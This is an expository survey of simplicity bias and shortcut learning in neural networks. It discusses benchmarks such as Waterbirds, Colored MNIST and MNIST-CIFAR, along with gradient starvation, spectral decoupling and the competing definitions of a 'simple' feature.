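# Simplicity bias in deep learning: why networks favour simple features, and how simplicity has been defined

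## What simplicity bias is

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural network training to produce simple functions, or functions that rely on simple features of the input, when many functions fit the training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. A large network can usually match those labels with many different functions, which give different outputs on inputs outside the set. Researchers largely agree that the tendency exists but disagree about what "simple" means. Their definitions range from the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes to the number of bits needed to write the function down.

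A network that sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds might be given a photograph of a gull on the sea. The photograph contains at least two features, which are properties of the input that carry information about the label. The bird is the core feature, because its species determines the label wherever the bird is. The water is a spurious feature. It correlates with the label in the training photographs, because waterbirds spend their time near water, but it does not determine the label.

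The predictivity of a feature is how often that feature alone gives the right label. If 95 of every 100 training birds stand on the expected background, the background has a predictivity of 95% and the bird has 100%, so on predictivity alone a network should use the bird. A classifier that uses only the background still labels 95% of photographs correctly, both in the training set and in any test set collected the same way. But it labels a gull in a bamboo forest as a landbird, and it gets every other mismatched photograph wrong too. A spurious feature that a model relies on in this way is called a shortcut.

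### Two claims under one name

"Simplicity bias" refers to two claims about neural networks. The first is that networks prefer simple functions, which researchers offer as a reason why networks generalise, or do well on examples outside the training set. The second is that networks prefer simple features, which researchers offer as a reason why they take shortcuts.

The claim about functions grew out of the question of whether networks memorise real data. They have the capacity to, since they can fit a training set with random labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether they do by training networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects), with between 20% and 80% of the examples corrupted. With random labels, accuracy on new, uncorrupted images peaked before the network had fitted most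 of its training set, then fell as it fitted the noise.

Arpit and colleagues measured complexity as the share of images whose predicted label could be flipped by a change too small for a person to notice. A high share means that the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the classifier switches labels, runs close to much of the data. The share rose sharply as the networks moved from real patterns to noise. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards, but said they did not know why.

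The claim about features comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which collected failures from across the field. Some classifiers missed a cow on a beach because they had learned to recognise grass, and a pneumonia detector had learned to recognise particular hospitals, partly from a metal token visible on the X-ray. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In their toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Geirhos and colleagues hold that networks always learn the easiest solution available. They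 leave mostly open what makes a solution easy, saying only that architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser all play a part.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) objected that work praising the bias had left "simple" vague, and argued that the bias can hurt. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) credits it as the first paper to concentrate on the harm. Shah and colleagues also described extreme simplicity bias, in which a network uses only the simplest feature even when others predict the label just as well. How extreme the bias is remains disputed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on the MNIST-CIFAR images Shah and colleagues built, networks do learn the harder feature, as seen in the leading components of what they have learned.

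The evidence for the first claim does not easily extend to the second, even though a function that uses only the background sounds simple. Arpit and colleagues compared patterns with memorised noise, and both the gull and the sea are patterns, so their experiments do not show which of the two a network learns first. Defining simplicity for features also requires somebody to divide the picture into parts, which is unnecessary when comparing whole functions. A preference for simplicity can also help or harm. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) repeats the waterbird example and adds the opposite case, where the preference keeps a network from using a complicated cue that would fail in a new setting.

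### Waterbirds and Colored MNIST

The gull in the bamboo forest comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto scenes from another, showing either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, which leaves 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. In the test set, which has 5,794 images according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), each kind appears equally often on land and on water.

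Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy, weighted to the proportions of the training set, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%. A shorter run shows the network's reliance on the background more clearly. After one pass through the training data, the average was 93.8% and the worst combination was 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% that a classifier using only the background would score.

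Some of that gap may have nothing to do with backgrounds. If 56 birds are 5% of the waterbirds, there are only about 1,100 waterbirds, and landbirds outnumber them by more than three to one. A network that favoured the more common label would also misclassify waterbirds on land. The labels are also imperfect, so although the dataset was designed for the bird to predict the label 100% of the time, it doesn't quite do so. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a "Corrected Waterbirds" alongside the original.

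Colored MNIST is the other standard case. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues gave handwritten digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the final label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. A network trained in the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. A network that was given the same digits in grey was 73.0% accurate on the test data.

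These numbers are weak evidence for simplicity bias, though people often cite them to illustrate it. Because of the flipped labels, the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, so colour is the better feature on the training data. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, any method that only minimises training error will tend to use colour. Waterbirds is a clearer example because the network relies on the less predictive feature.

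Later versions of Colored MNIST fix this problem. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, use only zeros and ones. The digit determines the label, and each image has the matching colour with probability (1 + α)/2, so colour can never predict the label better than shape does. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked a two-class version through training and found that the network learns colour almost immediately, while the digit becomes dominant only later. In that experiment, the bias delays learning of the core feature but doesn't prevent it. Results on Colored MNIST are therefore hard to compare without checking which version each study used.

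### How training works, and how to test what a network uses

Training starts from random parameters. The network makes a prediction, a loss function measures the prediction's error, and gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, the optimiser uses a small random batch of examples for each step (stochastic gradient descent) and repeats the step many thousands of times.

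For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy. If the network gives probability $p$ to the correct label, the loss on that example is $-\log p$. With two classes, the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's output score has size $1-p$. This is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, fifty times smaller. So once a network has learned to recognise water, it learns almost nothing more about gulls from images of them on the sea. Geirhos and colleagues similarly say that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. The 56 waterbirds on land do continue to affect training, but they are few enough for a large network to fit one by one. That would explain how Sagawa and colleagues could see perfect training accuracy on every combination and 60.0% on new birds from the worst combination.

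Much of the theory works in a special case, the kernel regime. In an extremely wide network each parameter barely moves during training, and the network behaves like its straight-line approximation around the starting parameters $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ gives each photograph $x$ a long list of numbers that stays fixed during training, so training amounts to linear regression with those numbers as features. Multiplying two photographs' lists entry by entry and summing the products measures how similarly the network treats them. This measure is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced it and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. When the kernel is constant and the loss is squared error, the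 network learns fastest along the kernel's largest principal components, which are roughly the directions in which the examples differ most, as measured by the kernel. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proved that a fully trained, sufficiently wide network makes the same predictions as regression with this kernel.

This framework lets researchers calculate how easy something is to learn before training begins. However, its features stay fixed, whereas ordinary networks develop their features during training, and Li and colleagues reject the framework for that reason.

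None of this shows which feature a given network uses. To test that, researchers shuffle features between examples. Shah and colleagues replace one feature in each test example with the same feature from a randomly chosen example, leaving the label and everything else unchanged. If shuffling the backgrounds in a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of bird drops accuracy to 50%, the network was relying on the background. If shuffling the birds instead changes nothing, the network was ignoring the birds, and the two results together establish extreme simplicity bias. Bombari and Mondelli use a graded variant for regression. They replace the core feature with an unrelated one, keep the background, and compute the covariance between the network's output and the original label. The covariance is zero if the network ignores the background.

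Shuffling works well on Waterbirds because its images were made by pasting cut-out birds onto backgrounds. To do the same with an ordinary photograph, someone has to decide where the bird ends, and must already suspect that the network relies on the background.

### What a definition has to do

Bombari and Mondelli write that earlier work formalised simplicity through Boolean functions, biases specific to one kind of model, one-dimensional features, and interactions between pairs of such features. But for high-dimensional natural data, they say it is unclear "what exactly makes the features easy or difficult to learn".

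The gull photograph shows why these definitions are hard to apply to real images. Boolean functions take short strings of plus and minus ones, and a photograph is not a short string of meaningful bits. A one-dimensional feature is a single number, while the sea covers thousands of pixels with waves, glare and several shades of blue. An account of how two features compete takes the strength of each as given. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) had already acknowledged part of this problem in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, the source of the model-specific definition on the list. They noted that earlier experiments used partly synthetic datasets, where the features are easy to name, because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature.

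Bombari and Mondelli have a replacement to offer, based on the variance of a feature, so they are not neutral judges. But the complaint has outlived their paper. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, say that a broadly applicable measure of simplicity "remains elusive", and Li and colleagues say that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of shortcut features. Zhang and colleagues want a measure that works across tasks and architectures, that one can compute for large trained models, and that training can optimise directly. The last of these is a demand on a tool, and a definition could explain the bias perfectly well without meeting it. For an explanation, these tests matter more:

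1. **Can one compute it without naming the features in advance?** On Waterbirds everybody knows to look at the background. Someone training a pneumonia detector has no particular reason to think of a metal token.
2. **Does it predict which feature a network uses?** The measure has to come from somewhere other than the network's final choice. Otherwise "networks learn the easy feature" just means that they learn what they learn. The hardest cases to predict are those where the network passes over a more predictive feature, as on Waterbirds.
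3. **Does it apply to photographs or text?** Text has shortcuts of its own. In a collection of sentence pairs that Sagawa and colleagues used, words such as "never" tend to go with the label "contradiction", and the language model BERT scored 82.5% on average but 65.7% on its worst group. A background fills most of a picture and "never" is one word in a sentence, so a definition that fits the sea behind the gull may have nothing to say about the word.

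## Counting the straight pieces of a decision boundary

Shah and colleagues define simplicity by the decision boundary that a feature needs. For a feature that is a single number, they count the smallest number of straight pieces with which a classifier that sees only that feature can reach the best possible accuracy. Write $z$ for the feature, $y$ for the label and $H_r$ for the set of classifiers with at most $r$ pieces. The count is then

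$$C(z)=\min\Big\{r:\ \max_{h\in H_r}\Pr[h(z)=y]=\max_{h}\Pr[h(z)=y]\Big\},$$

and a smaller count means a simpler feature.

Suppose $z$ lies between −1 and 1. If all the negative examples fall below −0.1 and all the positive ones above 0.1, a single cut at zero separates them, so the boundary has one piece. Shah and colleagues call this a linear block. If the negative examples instead lie in the middle with positive ones on both sides, no single cut separates the classes, and the classifier needs two. A slab is a stretch of the axis that holds only one class, so this is a 3-slab block. Each further slab adds one change of label, so $k$ slabs of alternating class need $k-1$ pieces (four for five slabs and six for seven).

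The definition uses the best possible accuracy, which need not be 100%, so it keeps simplicity separate from predictivity. In a noisy version of the linear block, 10% of the examples are placed at random between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever their label. A classifier can only guess on these, getting half right, so its accuracy cannot exceed 95%. One cut is still enough to reach that limit, so the noisy block is as simple as the clean one, although it predicts the label less well.

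### The slab datasets and MNIST-CIFAR

Shah and colleagues built datasets whose examples are lists of numbers, 50 by default. In the main datasets, one coordinate is a linear block and the other 49 are independent 5-slab or 7-slab blocks. Another dataset has one 5-slab block and 49 blocks with 7 slabs, to test whether networks also prefer the simpler of two features when both need a boundary with more than one straight piece. Without noise, every coordinate predicts the label perfectly. A random rotation then spreads each feature across all 50 inputs, so a network cannot get the simple feature from a single input.

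A network that uses all 50 features can have a larger margin, which is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest example, and so tolerate larger disturbances to its input. Averaging over all $d$ features gives a margin that grows like $\sqrt{d}$, whereas the margin from the linear feature alone does not depend on $d$. Earlier theorems had shown that gradient descent on linear networks finds the boundary with the largest margin, so one might expect a large nonlinear network to use all the features.

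Shah and colleagues also built an image dataset, MNIST-CIFAR. Each image places a handwritten digit above a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. The digit stands in for the linear block and the photograph for the slabs.

### What the shuffling tests found

Shah and colleagues shuffled either the simple feature or all the complex ones between test examples and measured the AUC, which they define as the area under the precision-recall curve. The AUC is 1.0 when the network scores every positive example above every negative one, and about 0.5 when its scores are unrelated to the label. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the AUC to about 0.5 in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, while shuffling all the complex features left it at 1.0. A wide network given 249 complex features and one simple one behaved the same way.

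When Shah and colleagues shuffled the complex features, even the networks' confidence was unaffected, with the distribution of output scores on positive examples staying essentially the same. The networks could learn slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained on the same number of examples without the linear coordinate.

On MNIST-CIFAR, four standard image networks had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.52 with the digits shuffled and 1.00 with the photographs shuffled. Changing the pairs of digits and objects made no real difference. The comparison is slightly weaker because GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached only 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. In practice, then, the digit was more predictive as well as supposedly simpler.

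The noisy linear block removes that doubt because its simple feature predicts the label less accurately than the slab features do. Shah and colleagues combined it with 49 clean 7-slab blocks and searched 180 combinations of training settings for the best result. The selected networks still scored about 95% on test data, the most the linear feature allows, and their accuracy fell to 50% when that feature's values were shuffled. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had evidently memorised many of the ambiguous training examples individually, although any one of the 49 slab features would have classified all of them correctly.

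Combining several networks did not help. In a harder version, where noise limited the linear feature to 75% accuracy, groups of three, five and ten independently trained networks all stayed at 75%, because every network relied on the same feature and made the same mistakes. Averaging did help on data with only 5-slab features, which are equally simple. Different networks happened to pick different slabs, so a group of ten improved test accuracy by about 20%.

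Adversarial training also failed to make networks use the more complex features. This method trains a network on inputs altered slightly to make it misclassify them, which should reward a large margin. Shah and colleagues tried it on data that had ten small-margin 5-slab features and ten 7-slab features with larger margins. The networks became robust by combining several 5-slab features and still did not use the 7-slab features. Once the alterations were too large for the 5-slab features alone to provide robustness, training broke down and accuracy fell to 50%.

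The paper draws the same conclusion for MNIST-CIFAR, but its numbers are confusing. The key column is headed "CIFAR10-randomized accuracy" and contains values near 50%, which would mean that the networks depended on the CIFAR photographs. The heading is probably a mistake, and the column probably shows accuracy with the MNIST digits shuffled, because ordinarily trained networks have the same values there and every other test shows that those networks ignore the photographs.

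A NeurIPS reviewer of Shah and colleagues' paper objected that one can always construct a dataset on which an algorithm that prefers simplicity will fail. That is a fair limit on the noisy result, which proves that the bias can lower accuracy on ordinary test data but doesn't show how often real data have this structure.

### Why the linear weight grows first

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem for a small case. Each example has a linear coordinate $x_1=y$, where $y$ is 1 or −1. Its slab coordinate $x_2$ is 0 for negative examples and either 1 or −1, with equal chance, for positive ones. The remaining $d-2$ coordinates are random noise. The network has one layer of $N$ hidden units,

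$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x),$$

with output weights $v_j$ fixed at $1/\sqrt N$ or $-1/\sqrt N$. Training adjusts only the $w_j$, which start very small. The loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-yf(x))$, which falls to zero once the network is right by a sufficient amount.

While the loss is above zero, each example that activates a hidden unit pushes the unit's weights in the direction $v_j\,y\,x$. For the linear coordinate, $y\,x_1=y^2=1$ on every example, so these examples all push the unit's linear weight in the same direction. About half the examples activate any given unit, so its linear weight moves by roughly $\eta v_j/2$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the step size.

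For the slab coordinate, $y\,x_2$ is 1 on the right-hand slab, −1 on the left-hand slab and 0 on negative examples. The pushes from the two slabs cancel unless the unit responds to one of them more than the other. Apart from sampling error, the total push is

$$\frac{\eta v_j}{4}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1+w_2}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1-w_2}{s}\right)\right],$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the unit's weights on the two coordinates, $s$ is the overall size of its noise weights and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bracket is zero when $w_2$ is zero and tiny when $w_2$ is tiny. The slab weight can only build on its own small starting value, while the linear weight receives a constant push from the start.

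After about $4/\eta$ steps, the linear weight is about $2/\sqrt N$. By then $yf(x)$ is close to 1 and the loss is close to zero, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. The slab weight has barely moved and is smaller than the linear weight by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms. The theorem covers training up to just before this point. Morwani and colleagues later extended the analysis to infinitely wide networks.

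However, the proof relies on the symmetry of the slab, which makes the pushes cancel, and not on the number of pieces. If positive examples fell on the right-hand slab three times as often as on the left, the feature would still need two cuts but would receive a steady push of its own. Features with 5 and 7 slabs are both symmetric, so the proof does not explain why networks prefer the 5-slab feature, a preference shown only by experiment.

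### How extreme the bias is

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, extreme simplicity bias persisted through every change they made to the size of the random starting weights, the regularisation and the optimiser. It also persisted with four common activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside a network, although *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports altering the bias by learning a new activation function for each dataset. The exception was when they first trained a network on 7-slabs alone, then added a linear feature and continued training. The network kept some of its reliance on the slabs but came to use the linear feature too. When they started halfway between the slab-trained network and a random one, the reliance on the slabs disappeared.

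*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) disputes the earlier result about optimisers. It replaces the slabs with overlapping bell-shaped clusters and proves that gradient descent learns a straight boundary from the first coordinate alone. It also analyses a simplified form of Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. In the simplified form, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, and the gradient sets only the direction. A small gradient therefore moves the second feature's weight as far as a large gradient moves the first feature's weight, and the network learns a bent boundary that uses both features. In the paper's experiments, Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent on the worst-performing groups in Waterbirds and three other standard datasets.

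Shah and colleagues had found no such benefit. With Adam, the AUC after shuffling the simple feature was still about 0.50. The random rotation may explain the difference. In the proof by Vasudeva and colleagues, each feature has its own input coordinate, so rescaling individual weights also rescales individual features. After a rotation, every weight acts on a mixture of all the features, so that advantage should largely disappear.

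The bias also depends on how fully the simple feature determines the label. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, changed MNIST-CIFAR so that the digit only narrowed the label to two classes. In training, for instance, the digit one appeared with both cars and cats, and only the photograph distinguished them. The network learned to use the digit first and then the photograph. When given a one with a photograph of a dog, it predicted "cat" 99% of the time. It had used the digit to rule out dogs, then picked the remaining class closest to the photograph. So a network will use the photographs when the digit leaves a large part of the task unsolved. With the noisy linear block, which left only 5% of the task unsolved, the networks memorised instead.

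The information the network had neglected was hard to recover afterwards. Du retrained only the final layer, using images in which the digit no longer indicated whether the photograph showed a car or a truck. Accuracy rose from 49.2% to 68.1%, well below the 87.8% of a network trained on the photographs alone. The earlier layers may therefore have lost some of the information needed to tell them apart.

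The most recent re-examination of MNIST-CIFAR is David Yunis's 2026 doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. Yunis trained a small four-layer network in up to 50 rounds. After each round, he split every weight matrix except the last into its singular directions (the input patterns the matrix responds to, ranked by strength) and recorded the top three. He started the next round with a fresh network and removed all the recorded directions from its weights and from every training step, so the network could not use them.

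To see which half of the image each network relied on, Yunis replaced one half with the corresponding half from the other class and kept the label. A network that uses only the digit misclassifies nearly every image when the digit is swapped this way, whereas random shuffling would make it wrong half the time. For the first, unrestricted network, swapping digits produced almost 100% error, and swapping photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping photographs produced errors above 60% or 70%. Error on normal validation images also rose, because the networks were now relying on a feature that is harder to learn.

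These results are consistent with those of Shah and colleagues. The first round reproduces the extreme bias with Adam. The two strongest directions in that network's first layer detect digits and have little signal in the half that receives the photograph. Networks used the photographs only after the procedure had blocked directions like these, so the finding does not mean that ordinary training learns the harder feature.

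Yunis also trained a simple classifier to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of the networks. It was right 65.1% of the time for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for those from late rounds, where guessing would give 50%. The middle layers therefore carry some information about the photograph, even in networks whose answers ignore it. This is compatible with the shuffling tests, which measure only the output. The gain of about four points is weak evidence for the method, since it is roughly as large as the uncertainty on the 69.3% figure.

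The thesis adds a way to steer a network away from its preferred feature without knowing what that feature is, which the shuffling test cannot do. So far it works only on a small scale. With larger image networks, Yunis found that the blocked networks did about as well as the same number of networks trained independently, and concluded that the blocked networks were probably learning the same features in a different arrangement.

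### Counting pieces in a photograph

Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious features in real data, such as the background of an image, are simple. Checking this on the gull at sea would require counting the pieces needed for "background" and for "bird". But neither feature is a coordinate of the photograph, because the coordinates are the brightness values of individual pixels, and no single pixel shows whether the scene is water or whether the bird is a gull.

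One could first build a detector that turns the photograph into a single number, such as a score for how watery the background is. If the detector is good, one threshold on its score separates water from land, and the background counts as a linear feature. A good detector for waterbirds would also need only one threshold, so the two features would be equally simple by this definition. Whatever makes the bird harder to learn would be inside the detector, which the definition does not cover.

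Counting pieces in pixel space does not work either. Even a 64-by-64-pixel photograph has 12,288 colour values, far more than the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. When each image has more colour values than there are training images, one flat boundary can almost always separate any two groups of them, even if the labels are random. The count on the training set would therefore be one for the background, probably one for the bird, and one for random labels. The definition avoids this by using the best accuracy over all possible photographs, but nobody knows what that accuracy is or which boundary reaches it.

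A third option is to count the straight pieces in a trained network's decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues note that such counts depend on the architecture and are hard to estimate for large networks. The counts also describe what a network has already learned, so they cannot be used to predict which feature it will choose. A network with a low count may still be a poor classifier. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) proposes a measure of generalisation based on the boundary's simplicity, but acknowledges that this measure can fail when simplicity bias has produced a straight boundary with a narrow margin.

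MNIST-CIFAR has the same gap, because Shah and colleagues never counted the pieces for either half. It is plausible that digits are simpler than photographs, and this ranking has become a convention. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025), for example, calls the dataset an established benchmark and takes the ranking as given. One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether MNIST is necessarily less complex than CIFAR-10, and noted that Shah and colleagues' paper offers no way to measure simplicity outside datasets built to have a known answer. The image experiments show that networks rely more on digits than on photographs of cars and trucks, but the explanation that digits need fewer pieces is an assumption.

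The bias is also weaker on Waterbirds than on the slabs. Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained network still classified 60% of its worst group correctly, so it must have been using the bird to some extent.

The definition works better for some shortcuts in text. The presence of the word "never" in a sentence can be coded as 0 or 1, and one straight cut separates the two values. But we can't read a number off the words that tells us whether one sentence contradicts another, so we can count the pieces for the shortcut but not for the feature that should replace it.

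## Feature strength and competition between pairs of features

Counting straight pieces measures the simplicity of each feature separately, so it doesn't explain why learning about the water should stop a network from also learning about the gull. Gradient starvation is an explanation for this competition. Once one feature is enough to classify an example confidently, that example contributes almost no gradient for learning any other feature.

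The cause is the cross-entropy gradient, which shrinks in proportion to $1-p$ as the network's probability $p$ for the correct label rises. The theory expresses this through margins. Let the label $y$ be 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and let $f(x)$ be the network's output score. The margin of an example is $m = y f(x)$, which for a linear classifier is the distance to the decision boundary multiplied by the size of the weights. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and $1-p$ becomes the example's gradient weight,

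$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4, a fall of about 28 times.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a class in which every example contains one feature and a fraction $q$ also contain another, with neither feature present in the other class. For waterbirds, these might be a bill visible in every photograph and webbed feet visible in one photograph in ten. Under some assumptions about the starting weights, the network's score for the feet grows at most $q$ times as fast as its score for the bill. When the network is 99.99% confident in the label from the bill alone, it is at most 72% confident from the feet alone, although webbed feet guarantee the label. Much of this gap arises because the feet are rarer, so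 they would get a tenth as many updates even if the gradient never shrank. The shrinking gradient then keeps the score for the feet from catching up.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs. A network trained on these images scored 100% on new images altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The network therefore relied on brightness, but any account of shortcuts would predict that, so the experiment is weak evidence for gradient starvation in particular.

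### Strength, response and coupling

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a formal definition. They work in the kernel regime, where each photograph has a fixed list of gradients and the output is a weighted sum of that list. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix with one such list per row, $\theta$ the change in the parameters since the start of training, and $Y$ the diagonal matrix of labels. The definitions come from the singular value decomposition

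$$Y\Phi = U S V^{\top}.$$

- Feature $j$ is the $j$th column of $V$, a direction in the space of parameters.
- Its strength is the singular value $s_j$, which is large when many examples contain a lot of the feature.
- The entry $u_{ij}$ of $U$ is the amount of feature $j$ in example $i$, with a positive sign if it supports the correct label.
- The network's response to the feature is $z_j=\sum_i u_{ij}m_i$, the sum of the examples' margins, each weighted by how much of the feature the example contains.

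Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues' Theorem 2 says when this happens. It takes two features that overlap slightly, so that

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{1-\delta^2} & -\delta\\ \delta & \sqrt{1-\delta^2}\end{pmatrix}$$

for a small positive $\delta$, and a network trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the parameters. If $s_1 > s_2$, then

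$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0,$$

where the star marks the value at the end of training.

Writing the penalty in terms of responses makes the reason easier to see. The smallest parameters that produce a given set of responses have $\lVert\theta\rVert^2=\sum_j z_j^2/s_j^2$, so the same response adds less to the penalty when the feature is stronger. As feature 1 gets stronger, the network uses it more. Because of the overlap, this raises the margin of the example that mainly contains feature 2, which lowers that example's gradient weight and leaves less gradient for feature 2. If $\delta$ is zero, each feature occurs in only one example and the two do not compete.

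Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with two training examples. Feature 1 supports the correct label in both, with weights 0.8 and 0.6, while feature 2 has weights −0.6 and 0.8. With $\lambda=1$ and $s_2=2$, increasing $s_1$ from 2 to 6 raises the response to feature 1 from 1.46 to 3.62 and lowers the response to feature 2 from 0.21 to 0.16. This effect is much milder than extreme simplicity bias. The theorem gives only the direction of the change, not its size.

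They found a starker case with an ordinary network and points in a plane. The two classes formed interlocking crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Dropout, weight decay, batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary. The vertical coordinate carried as much information as before, so the network changed because the horizontal coordinate had become sufficient.

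Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, object that strength mixes up predictivity with availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature. For example, suppose a feature's value is $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, plus noise of variance 1, all multiplied by a scale $a$. Increasing $\mu$ makes the feature more predictive, while increasing $a$ only enlarges its values. In a linear model, the feature's squared strength is proportional to $a^2(1+\mu^2)$, which grows with both. A feature that predicts the class correctly 90% of the time therefore has the same strength as pure noise on a scale 1.6 times larger.

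Strength can also fail to measure predictivity at all. Randomly relabelling every training photograph would leave every strength unchanged, because multiplying a row of a matrix by −1 does not change its singular values. The labels affect only the signs in $U$. So even if we know that the water is stronger than the bird, we can't tell whether the network would prefer the water because it is easy or because it is informative.

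### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the parameters with a penalty on the outputs, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f(x_i)^2$. Since $y$ is 1 or −1, $f(x_i)^2$ equals $m_i^2$, and the whole training objective becomes

$$\sum_i\left[\log(1+e^{-m_i})+\frac{\lambda}{2}m_i^2\right].$$

Each bracket contains the margin of only one example. A very wide network has enough parameters to set every margin separately, so each margin settles where the loss and the penalty balance, at $1/(1+e^{m})=\lambda m$. Every example therefore has the same margin $m^*$ (for instance, 4 if $\lambda$ is about 0.0045). The response to feature $j$ is then $m^*\sum_i u_{ij}$, which does not depend on any feature's strength, so making the water stronger can no longer lower the response to the bird.

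The method also did well on ordinary networks, although it is not entirely clear from the experiments why. On the original Colored MNIST, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network that saw only grey digits. The network trained with the method had still learned colour. On images with a colour but no digit, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, but it was much less confident, so the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present. However, colour predicts the label better than the digit does in that training set, so the ordinary network could have failed without starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test data to choose the settings for every method they compared.

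CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is more similar to Waterbirds. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.35% to 83.24% and lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%. This version of the method pulled the outputs towards a target value instead of zero. Each hair colour had its own target and penalty, and Pezeshki and colleagues chose all four values to maximise worst-group accuracy.

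On CIFAR-10, which has no planted shortcut, accuracy on clean images hardly changed, but accuracy on images altered to mislead the network rose from 30.1% to 67.7%. This is consistent with the result on the crescents, where a network that used only one coordinate had a decision boundary close to the data.

### Shortcuts as a result of large margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, constructed a task that does not meet the conditions of the starvation theorem but still produces a shortcut. Each example is a list of 300 numbers. One represents the bird and always equals the label. Another represents the water; it matches the label 90% of the time, and they multiply it by $B=10$. The other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the water matched the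 label only 10% of the time.

The model classified all its training examples correctly but scored below 40% on the test data, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. Its test accuracy was about 90% where water and bird agreed and about 30% where they disagreed. It had used the noise to fit the hundred or so mismatched training examples.

The starvation theorem assumes that the gradient lists of different examples are nearly at right angles, with inner products close to zero. In this task, two examples with the same bird and the same water have an inner product of $10^2+1=101$, plus noise. Spectral decoupling still raised test accuracy to 100%, so the theorem cannot explain why it works here.

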